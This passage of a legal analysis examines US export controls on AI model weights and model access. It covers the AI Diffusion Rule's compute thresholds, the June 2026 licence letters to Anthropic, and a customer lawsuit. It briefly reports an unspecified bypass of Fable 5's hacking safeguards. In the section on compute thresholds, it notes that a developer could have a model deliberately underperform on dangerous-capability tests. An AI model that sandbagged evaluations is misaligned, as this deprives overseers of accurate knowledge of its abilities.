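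### Licences, staff and cloud providers

Weights covered by 4E091 needed a licence for every destination, including Canada and the United Kingdom. A licence exception allowed companies headquartered in the 19 listed places to receive weights anywhere outside D:5 countries and Macau, if they stored them in a sufficiently secure facility. BIS would presume denial for companies headquartered elsewhere, including in Poland, Switzerland and Israel. Because eligibility depended on a company's headquarters rather than its data centre's location, an American developer could have copied its weights to its own secure data centre in India, while an Indian company with a data centre in Germany would have faced a presumption of denial.

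The security conditions, which AGORA reproduces, required the company to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how quickly data could leave through each connection to them. Any connection fast enough to extract the weights within six months had to go through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a two-terabyte model, that means any connection faster than about 127 kilobytes per second, a rate much slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

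The rule also covered some weights that foreign companies produced abroad, because BIS treated chips as major components of a "plant" that manufactures weights. For example, if a French company used chips subject to the EAR to train a closed model in France with more than 10^26 operations, the weights were subject to the EAR even if no American had worked on them.

Without an exemption, the entry would have caused immediate difficulty for American developers, which employ many foreign researchers. BIS therefore exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the 19 listed places. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American developer could work with the weights without a licence. In the EAR, the phrase covers people employed for at least a year and some long-term contractors, so a summer intern or a visiting academic would not have qualified.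 In its explanation of the rule, BIS described the exemption as covering anyone such companies employed, which was broader than the regulation's wording.

The exemption was also limited to the main control, which BIS imposed for reasons of regional stability. A separate anti-terrorism control applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea, and the exemption did not mention it, so an Iranian researcher without a green card would apparently still have needed a licence. The exemption is further evidence that BIS regarded weights as technology, because deemed exports of object code need no exemption.

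BIS added a warning for cloud providers to its list of red flags, which are signs that a transaction may lead to a violation. In its example, an American cloud provider trains an above-threshold model for the US subsidiary of a company headquartered outside the listed places. Giving the weights to the subsidiary within the United States is not an export. But if the subsidiary then sends them to its parent without a licence, the provider might have aided and abetted that violation.

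BIS advised providers to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one. The red flag did not itself require a licence for the training, but a provider that ignored it would find it harder to deny later that it had known about the export.

### How open models limited the control

The rule did not control published weights, which fall outside the EAR. BIS also wanted to avoid controlling closed weights that were no more useful than those anyone could download, because nobody would have much reason to steal them. Two tests in the notes to 4E091 were meant to exclude such weights.

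The open-frontier test compared a closed model with the most advanced published one. BIS would work out how many operations a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the published model on widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt, even if its training used more than 10^26. To give companies certainty, BIS stated that the figure should not fall as training methods improved.

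The extra-training test applied to closed models built on published ones. A developer could download an open model, train it further and keep the result private. The new weights stayed exempt unless the additional training exceeded a limit, which was the higher of these two numbers:

- 2.5 × 10^25 operations
- 25 per cent of the figure from the open-frontier test

The percentage was not based on the training of the particular open model the developer started from. This is easy to misread because the rule's conditions for approved data centres did use 25 per cent of the original model's training. BIS's explanation also gave the fixed number as 2 × 10^25, while the control list entry gave 2.5 × 10^25.

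The following example uses invented numbers. The most advanced published model, Oak, took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, but the best published methods could now match it with 1.6 × 10^26. The open-frontier figure is therefore 1.6 × 10^26. A quarter of that is 4 × 10^25, which is higher than 2.5 × 10^25, so it becomes the limit on extra training. Three companies have closed models:

| Model | How the company trained it | Total operations | Below the open-frontier figure? | Within the extra-training limit? | Controlled? |
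|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | From scratch | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Does not apply | No |
| Birch | Oak plus 3 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 | No | Yes | No |
| Cedar | Oak plus 4.5 × 10^25 | 2.45 × 10^26 | No | No | Yes |

If the limit had been 25 per cent of the operations used to train Oak, it would have been 5 × 10^25 operations and Cedar would have been exempt. Birch is exempt only because it is built on Oak. A company that used the same 2.3 × 10^26 operations to train a model from scratch would need a licence to export it.

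Ash's status depends on what other developers publish. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the open-frontier figure would have been below 10^26 and Ash would have been controlled. Publishing Oak releases Ash from the control, whether Oak's publisher is in California or China. As Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so the exemption would be hard to reverse.

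The open-frontier test also had a weakness because it measured a closed model by its training operations rather than its abilities. A company with better unpublished methods could train a model far more capable than Oak with only 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the model would still be exempt. Because BIS had fixed the figure so that it could not fall, this gap would have widened as training methods improved.

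### How the entry ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS's complaint that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and would hold back American innovation. BIS promised a much simpler replacement.

The formal repeal took another 18 months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. The draft was meant to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule.

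Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the May 2025 announcement. In a decision dated 12 May, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the GAO concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The law firm Pillsbury reports that BIS had not submitted the policy. Another law firm, Miller & Chevalier, confirms in a mid-2026 review that BIS had still not removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the Code of Federal Regulations.

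Entry 4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's model. The entry would have been of little use for restricting access, because BIS had written the rule to leave access to models through applications and programming interfaces unrestricted. But a developer that copied covered weights to a London server in early 2026 without meeting the exception's conditions was formally violating the regulation, although BIS had publicly promised not to enforce it.

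BIS rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, effective immediately. Morrison Foerster confirms that this removed 4E091 from the control list. The provision on weights trained abroad covered only weights in that entry, so it now applies to nothing.

### The status of weights now

Closed weights are now EAR99 at most, whatever the size of the training run. If they are technology or software, they are still subject to the EAR, and their owner needs a licence to send them to an embargoed country such as Iran, Cuba or North Korea, or to most companies on the Entity List. The end-use controls on weapons of mass destruction, missiles and military intelligence still apply, and BIS can add requirements for an individual company by letter.

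Otherwise, the owner can export the weights without a licence. An American developer could sell the weights of its best model to an ordinary commercial bank in Shanghai, if it had no reason to expect that they would be put to a forbidden use or passed on to a forbidden recipient. It could also give a copy to a Chinese researcher in its San Francisco office. Developers that keep their weights secret do so mainly to protect their business, not because the law requires it.

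### The satellite-imagery listing of 2020

BIS had listed a kind of AI software five years before the AI Diffusion Rule, but in much narrower terms. In January 2020 it added software specially designed to train a neural network to analyse satellite images and similar geographical data automatically. The software had to have four features:

- a graphical interface in which the user marks examples of an object, such as a vehicle
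- a step that standardises the examples' size, colour and rotation
- training of a deep convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, to detect the object
- use of the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern

Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS used the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items it considers worth controlling but that have no entry of their own. The Y stands for any of the five group letters, and software is group D, so this software became 0D521. To use the series, BIS must find that an item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that there are foreign policy reasons to control it.

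A listing in the series lasts one year, during which BIS can seek agreement from other countries or write a permanent entry. BIS can normally extend the listing twice, by a year each time, and only the head of BIS can authorise a longer extension. If BIS does nothing, the item becomes EAR99. BIS extended the satellite-imagery listing in January 2021, and the normal three-year limit for that listing was January 2023.

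The 2020 entry was easy to apply, because a company could compare its product with the list of features without measuring how much computing went into it. It also put little burden on other AI developers. But a company could escape it by leaving out one feature, such as the graphical interface. The entry also would not cover a general-purpose model that can find vehicles in satellite photographs, because its developer did not specially design it for that task. The entry described the software used to train a network, so it is doubtful whether it covered the resulting weights if a company sent them separately.

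BIS could use the 0Y521 series to control weights again at short notice. The series' time limit might suit a field in which the world's most advanced model can become ordinary within a year or two. BIS would still have to define the models it wanted to control.

### Training compute as a measure of danger

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights based on training compute, the number of operations used to train the model. BIS called compute a reasonable proxy for performance because research shows that models of a given architecture generally improve with more of it. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they can tell beforehand whether the finished weights will need a licence. Few companies have enough chips to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it affects almost no one else.

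Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. One reason is that training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 could be matched with about 1.5 × 10^25 by November 2026, when BIS deleted the entry.

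Supporters of thresholds can reply that leading developers use better methods to build stronger models rather than to save compute, so the most capable models still tend to use the most compute. This supports thresholds as a way to keep the United States ahead of its rivals, because a threshold can follow the frontier if BIS keeps raising it. It does little to support them as a way to keep terrorists from getting help with a biological weapon, because that danger depends on a fixed level of ability, which takes less compute to reach every year.

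Specialised models could also be dangerous after far fewer than 10^26 operations. To illustrate the risks, BIS described a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could help non-experts make weapons. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had dealt with this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Entry 4E091 had no such lower threshold.

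Compute used after training can also matter, because many models give better answers if they run for longer on each question. 4E091 did not count this compute. The omission is less serious for a control on weights, because anyone who obtains the weights needs chips to run the model for longer, and BIS controls the chips separately.

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute should serve as a first filter for identifying models that need closer examination, but should not on its own determine what precautions a developer must take. Their argument supports only part of what BIS did. Under 4E091, BIS required a licence for every destination for closed models that passed the thresholds, with a presumption of denial for most of the world, without first requiring a test for dangerous capabilities.

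BIS said it would consider better measures of capability as they became available. A direct test of dangerous abilities would fit the purpose of the control more closely but would be harder to administer. Testers can miss abilities that a user later brings out with better prompts or a little extra training. A developer that wants to avoid a licence requirement also has a reason to make its model perform badly on the test, but would find it much harder to hide a training run that occupied thousands of chips for months.

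## Access to a running model and its answers

Most users of a frontier model receive only its answers to their prompts, not its weights. The US government first required an export licence for this kind of access in June 2026, for two Anthropic models. It withdrew the requirement after eighteen days, before any court had ruled on it.

### The letters to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

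On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to obtain a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Letters of this kind usually concern particular customers, and Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

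Anthropic described the order as a ban on access by "any foreign national". The legal term, "foreign person", excludes permanent residents but includes foreign companies and governments. Under either definition, the company had no reliable way to check in real time which of its users the order covered. Within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the letter did not mention. Its other models stayed available.

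Lutnick relaxed the requirement on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained for another four days, so during that time a foreign engineer at Anthropic could work with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not with Fable 5, which was built for the public.

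On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), his letter recorded commitments by Anthropic to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

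The commitments go well beyond who may receive an export to how a company runs its safeguards, including for customers in the United States, over whom export control law gives the department no obvious power. In a letter released in August by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators asked what legal authority the administration relies on when it seeks changes to a model as an alternative to an export control.

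### What the government and Anthropic said about the risk

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported from a copy of Lutnick's letter, in which he wrote that he had acted because of a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not set out the evidence. Rozenshtein summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and Sacks said the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and on this account it turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused.

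Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, the company wrote that it had seen the technique reveal a small number of known, minor flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It added that the US government had helped test the safeguards before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

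Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had written the report and that, in one case, Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. It found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including some of its own much weaker ones. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

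If Anthropic's comparison is right, the bypass gave a foreign intelligence service nothing that it could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government has not published an evaluation to compare it with. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That finding is evidence that the safeguards work well in general, but it does not show what this bypass made possible. Officials may also have worried more about future bypasses than about this one, since Anthropic says that no developer can make a model fully resistant to them.

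In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they don't have to approve is-informed letters.

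*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler presented the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. For now, the main framework is a June executive order under which developers may show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not do so. So although the programme is voluntary, a developer that declines has reason to fear a letter like Anthropic's.

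### Whether a model is an item

The letter was lawful only if the models were items subject to the EAR, the department had the power to require a licence for them by letter, and giving someone access counted as an export, reexport or transfer.

The letter named the two models themselves, not their weights or source code. Mayer Brown believe Commerce had never before treated a model itself as a controlled item. Commerce could cite the word "models" in the EAR's definition of technology, but Mayer Brown trace that word to at least 1996, long before systems like Fable 5 existed.

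The department has a better argument based on the files that make up a model. The program that runs the weights is software, and the weights are arguably technology, so both are probably subject to the EAR even though no entry on the control list describes them.

This argument makes the rest of the case harder because customers never receive those files. The department could say instead that "the model" means the running system, which customers do use. But the running system looks like a service, and BIS has long advised that computing supplied over a network is a service outside the EAR. To win, the department would have to define the model as both an item and something a customer receives.

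### The powers the department cited

Lutnick relied partly on section 744.22 of the EAR, which restricts exports for military intelligence. BIS (2021) added these controls to carry out an instruction in ECRA. Under paragraph (b), BIS can tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries. The power covers any item subject to the EAR, so the department did not need a control list entry for the models.

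BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea. But Lutnick's letter applied to users in Canada, Britain and everywhere else. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of this section odd and notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

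The department could answer that the list limits where an item might end up, even if the exporter first sends it somewhere else. If a dealer in Dubai is likely to pass equipment on to Russian military intelligence, BIS can require a licence for the sale to the dealer. Similarly, a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Toronto, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell who its users were. On this reasoning, a customer in any country might give a forbidden user access.

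That is a serious argument for some control, but section 744.22(b) refers to "specific" exports, and a requirement covering every foreign person is not specific in any ordinary sense. The argument is weakest for Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic knows who its British engineer in San Francisco is and can supervise her work, so the department would need some reason to think she might pass the model to Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for the finding of risk, but they know of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground.

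Lutnick also cited section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, a part of ECRA on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The section, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the Commerce Secretary to control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". It expressly allows interim controls, including notice to a particular person that an export needs a licence, so Congress clearly had such letters in mind.

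But the government must first identify the technology. Subsection (a) of the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* gives that task to an interagency process that includes the secretaries of Defense, Energy and State. The process looks for technologies that are essential to national security and that certain other controls do not already cover, and it must include a public comment period. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the statutory process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the criteria for lifting the requirement.

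The department might reply that interim controls would be of little use if it had to finish a long public process first. The wording weighs against this, because it lets the Secretary act before writing a full regulation once the process has identified a technology, but does not mention technologies not yet identified. The department might also point to November 2018, when BIS invited public comment on a list of possible emerging technologies that included neural networks. But the categories on that list were very broad, and the request came years before models like Fable 5 existed.

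Kessler's testimony doesn't resolve this. He may well be right that an is-informed letter under section 744.22 needs no interagency review, but Congress wrote an interagency process into section 4817. If a court rejected section 4817 as a basis, the department could still defend the letter, but only under section 744.22, which has the country limits.

### Whether using a model is an export

The department's hardest task is to show that a customer who uses a model has received it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending technology-transfer laws to "the mere usage" of AI models. The department has to argue this differently for users abroad than for users in the United States.

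An export to a user abroad requires sending or taking an item out of the country. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, only the answer leaves the United States. An export to a foreign person in the United States can occur without anything crossing a border, but it requires a release, meaning an inspection or exchange that reveals technology or source code.

BIS explained the limits of this idea in a 2016 rule discussed in Harvard Law Review. Seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and theoretical or potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing. For example, a visitor who walks past a machine on a factory tour has not received the technology for making it unless she could learn it by looking.

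A Fable 5 user sees even less than the visitor, because she receives text but does not see the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology. The EAR's rule on passwords leads to the same result, because a customer's login gives access to the model's answers but not to its weights.

The exclusion of object code makes the department's position even harder to defend. An American company can give a foreign engineer in California a complete compiled program without making a deemed export. It would be strange if letting her use a program on the company's servers were more tightly controlled than giving her a copy. To avoid the exclusion, the department would have to argue that a model is technology rather than software. It could, since BIS once listed weights as technology, but it would still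 have to show that using a model reveals the technology in it.

### Distillation as a reason to treat access as transfer

The department's best argument that access amounts to release may rest on distillation. A developer that trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers never sees the original weights but may end up with a model that can do many of the same things. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities in this way. According to the Harvard Law Review, the department will probably make this argument.

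The argument is persuasive as policy. If weights are controlled to keep a capability from a rival, it matters little whether the rival steals the weights or reproduces what the model can do. The argument is weaker as a reading of the regulations, because the risk that a user might distil a model is a form of potential access. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat the transfer of object code to a foreign person in the United States as a release of the source code.

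The AI Diffusion Rule also weighs against the department's position, because BIS addressed distillation there but left customers' access to the original model unrestricted. BIS would have had little reason to write the rule that way if it regarded access as a release of the model.

The department would have a better case against a laboratory known to be distilling a model. Suppose a provider discovers that a Chinese laboratory has opened thousands of accounts and is training a model on the answers, and lets it continue. The original model's abilities are then actually being transferred, although the laboratory receives only answers and the weights it produces will differ from the originals. This might justify a licence requirement for that laboratory, or for bulk use, but it does little to justify one for a Canadian programmer who asks a few dozen questions a day.

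Other US laws do cover services. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia include certain cloud-based services, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the President power over transactions and over property in which foreigners have an interest, as well as over exports. According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce probably cannot borrow this approach, because the EAR are based on ECRA and depend on there being an export, reexport or transfer. IEEPA would also be an awkward basis for a similar order, because it does not allow controls on "informational materials" and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

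BIS did not adopt the June theory in its November 2026 rule, which restricts rented computing power only through the chips in the data centre. BIS described the rule as a measure on remote access to chips and servers. No general rule in the EAR now requires a licence just because a foreign customer uses a model.

The November rule may still apply to a developer that sells its model's answers but rents out no computing power. Morrison Foerster describe the rule as covering data centres that provide significant computing power "to or for" companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. If a developer runs its model in Japan and sells answers to a large Chinese company, one could argue that the chips provide computing power "for" that company. The developer would then need a licence for the chips once they passed the threshold. A narrower reading would apply the rule only when customers run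 their own programs on the chips.

### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, which does not depend on treating access as a transfer of the model. An answer can itself contain technology, and the user undoubtedly receives the answer. If the user is abroad, the information has left the country. If she is a foreign person in California, the written exchange is a release.

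On its own, this theory covers many answers but restricts few of them. Many technical answers contain information necessary for the development or use of some item, even an ordinary one such as a bicycle. Unless that information is published, the answers are subject to the EAR, but most would be classified as EAR99 and need no licence for ordinary customers in most countries.

A licence requirement based on the control list generally applies only to technology that is "required" for a listed item's controlled performance. The EAR use "necessary" to help decide whether information is technology at all, and "required" to help decide whether a control list entry covers it. Mayer Brown write that the EAR use "required" where the statute has "necessary", which leaves out this distinction.

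Take an invented entry that controls clocks that gain or lose less than one microsecond a day, along with the technology required to make them. A clockmaker in Shanghai has a design that drifts by five microseconds a day. She asks an American model for help and receives four answers:

| Answer | Already published? | Does it take the clock past the limit? | Result under the invented entry |
|---|---|---|---|
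| An explanation of why quartz crystals vibrate steadily | Yes, in textbooks | No | Outside the EAR |
| A new design for the case, which cuts the drift to 2 microseconds | No | No | Subject to the EAR, but the entry does not cover it |
| A correction formula from a journal, which cuts the drift to 0.8 microseconds | Yes | Yes | Outside the EAR |
| A new correction formula based on her own measurements, which cuts the drift to 0.8 microseconds | No | Yes | Needs a licence if the entry applies to China |

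Only the last answer needs a licence, because of its content. Under the June letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give her any answer, including all four of these, regardless of content.

The model's provider would most likely be the exporter in this example. The EAR define an exporter as the person in the United States who has the authority to determine and control the sending of an item out of the country. The clockmaker chose the question, but she is in Shanghai. The provider runs the servers, decides who may have an account and can block an answer before it leaves.

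The provider is more like an engineering consultant who writes a report for a foreign client than a company that rents out computers, although no person at the provider wrote or read the answer. The provider could prefer the rental comparison, because a company that rents out computers is not responsible for what customers calculate on them. But those customers bring their own programs and do their own engineering, whereas the clockmaker got a solution from the provider.

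Others besides the model's provider can be exporters too. An American software company might build a product on the model and pass its answers to customers abroad, giving both the company and the provider some control over what leaves the country. If an American user gets the formula and emails it to a friend in Shanghai, the user is the exporter of the email. If the model runs on servers in Frankfurt and answers a German user, the answer isn't sent from the United States, so the government would need another basis for jurisdiction, such as treating the answer as US-origin technology.

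An answer that a model assembles from public sources is harder to classify. If the answer only repeats or summarises published information, that information still counts as published. But a model can combine facts from six papers into a method that none of them contains. The facts remain outside the EAR, but a private reply to one customer does not publish the method. The customer and the provider may not know whether anyone has described the method before.

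A licence requirement based on the control list applies whether or not the exporter knows that it does. A provider that sends millions of answers a day cannot have an export lawyer read them all, so in practice it would have to rely on automatic filters for listed subjects. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers already do something similar, though the company designed them to prevent harm, not to apply the control list.

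Entry 4E001, which covers some technology for developing "intrusion software", is the closest existing control on the hacking abilities that worried the government. It excludes exchanges to report a vulnerability to those who can fix it or to respond to an attack. If Fable 5 helped someone find and report a flaw, its answer might therefore fall outside the entry, while working attack code for another purpose might be covered.

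The theory of controlled answers fits the government's concern about cyberattacks better than the theory that access is a transfer, but it does not fit Lutnick's letter. He required a licence for the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop or use. Harvard Law Review adds that restricting answers a model has not yet given is again a restriction on potential access. The department could defend a complete ban as a precaution only if the filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, and Rozenshtein notes that the two sides disagreed about whether they could be.

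### A customer, an engineer and a safety tester

The theories have very different effects on different people. Suppose a customer in Toronto uses the public version of a model, a foreign engineer without a green card works on its weights at the developer's office in San Francisco, and a researcher at a British government institute tests the model before release with some safeguards switched off. The table assumes the relevant control applies to each person's country.

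| Person | Control on weights | Control on certain answers | Control on all access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer in Toronto | No licence | Licence for a controlled answer, which the safeguards may block anyway | Licence |
| Engineer in San Francisco | Licence, if weights count as technology | Licence for a controlled answer | Licence |
| Tester in London | No licence, unless she also receives the weights | Licence more often, because she asks for dangerous answers and fewer filters stop them | Licence |

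A control on weights mainly affects the engineer, even though the developer may need her to repair a safeguard. Rozenshtein warned in June that such a control could keep researchers from working on the problem that worried the government. Lutnick's exemption of 26 June dealt with this for Mythos 5 by allowing Anthropic's foreign employees to work on the model again.

A control on answers puts the tester in an awkward position, because her job is to find out whether the model will give dangerous help, and a successful test may produce information that the control list covers. A developer may also tell her in writing how its safeguards work. That is an ordinary exchange of technology, but the explanation is probably EAR99 and needs no licence for Britain.

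The example is close to what happened in June. Anthropic lists the UK's AI Security Institute among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A foreign government is a foreign person, so while the letter was in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence before the institute could test the model again. CAISI is part of the US government and could test the new safeguards without one. The exemption for Mythos 5 did not obviously help the UK institute, since Anthropic described the approved recipients as US organisations.

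### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One of Anthropic's customers challenged the letter in court, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relied on Fable 5 to build it. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June, asking a judge to set the order aside, and that it planned to seek an injunction.

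Legion argued that the order exceeded the powers Congress granted in ECRA and IEEPA. It claimed that giving customers access to a model in the cloud is not a release under ECRA or the EAR's definition of an export. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, it also argued that no export control classification covers such access. This would not be enough on its own, because section 744.22 applies to items that no entry describes. The argument about release is central to the case, since the letter restricted only exports, reexports and transfers. Legion also made a claim about the free flow of information.

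The focus on statutory power was partly necessary because ECRA exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies. A plaintiff challenging an export control decision therefore has to argue that the department acted outside its authority or violated the Constitution, and can't simply ask a court to find the decision arbitrary or poorly explained.

Legion also had to show that the government had caused its loss, because Anthropic had switched off the model, and for more people than the letter required. Legion relied on a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that Anthropic had made no independent decision and had only obeyed under threat of penalties. The government could have replied that the letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Legion's American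 staff. Legion's best answer would have been that the letter did cover the Canadian developers.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore never decided any of this, and if the department sends another letter like the one of 12 June, its recipient will have no judgment to rely on. Legion might have tried to continue, because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the requirement and a defendant cannot always end a lawsuit by suspending the conduct at issue. But it had its model back, and a small company had little to gain from litigating the meaning of "release".

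## Published material and open-weight models

The June letter could restrict Fable 5 only if the model was subject to the EAR. Published technology and software are not subject to the EAR, so BIS cannot require a licence for weights once their developer has published them. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have released open-weight models that anyone can download, and the status of these models under US export law depends almost entirely on what "published" means.

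### What counts as published

Section 734.7 of the EAR defines the term. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text, unclassified technology or software is published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section lists five routes as examples:

- subscriptions open to any individual who wants to obtain or buy the information
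- libraries and other collections open to the public
- unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or similar event that the interested public can generally attend
- unlimited distribution in any other form, including posting on a website open to the public
- submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or similar work to certain people, with the intention of making it public if they accept it

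The recipients of submissions are co-authors, editors, reviewers, researchers conducting fundamental research, and organisers of open conferences. Developers usually publish weights by posting them on a website.

BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of answers to exporters' questions, explains how the agency reads the definition of "published". Copyright is not a restriction on further dissemination, so a copyrighted book counts as published. A doctoral thesis counts if readers can easily get it from the university library. A conference can be open even if the organisers invite only leading researchers, as long as they choose people for their scientific competence. It is not open if they ban note-taking, because attendees then cannot take the information away with them.

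Publishing something for the first time can also send it abroad, as when a researcher emails an unpublished paper on a controlled technology to a foreign journal. BIS says the researcher needs no licence, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". By the same reasoning, a developer needs no licence to publicly post previously unreleased weights.

Before BIS adopted the definition in 2016, some commenters thought it was too generous. One called internet posting a "loophole" because a site could be obscure and the definition didn't say how long a posting had to stay online. BIS kept the definition and confirmed that anything published this way is outside the EAR. The November 2026 rule deals with chips, data centres and chip design, and Morrison Foerster lists no change to section 734.7 among the rule's main provisions.

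### Published files that BIS still controls

Section 734.7 has two exceptions. One is for encryption software in entry 5D002 of the control list, which stays subject to the EAR after publication unless it is object code and the matching source code meets the conditions in section 742.15(b). Publicly available source code that meets those conditions is also outside the EAR, but its publisher must notify BIS if it uses non-standard cryptography, which roughly means methods that no standards body has adopted and nobody has published. A programmer who posts both the source code and the compiled version of an ordinary encryption program therefore takes both outside the EAR, but the compiled version remains subject to the EAR if she posts it alone.

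The other exception covers files for making guns. BIS added it in January 2020, when it took over export controls on many firearms from the State Department. Software or technology for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, stays subject to the EAR if someone posts it online in a format ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. A written description of the same part falls under the ordinary rule for published material, and, as the exception is worded, a design file that the user must convert before a machine can use it does too.

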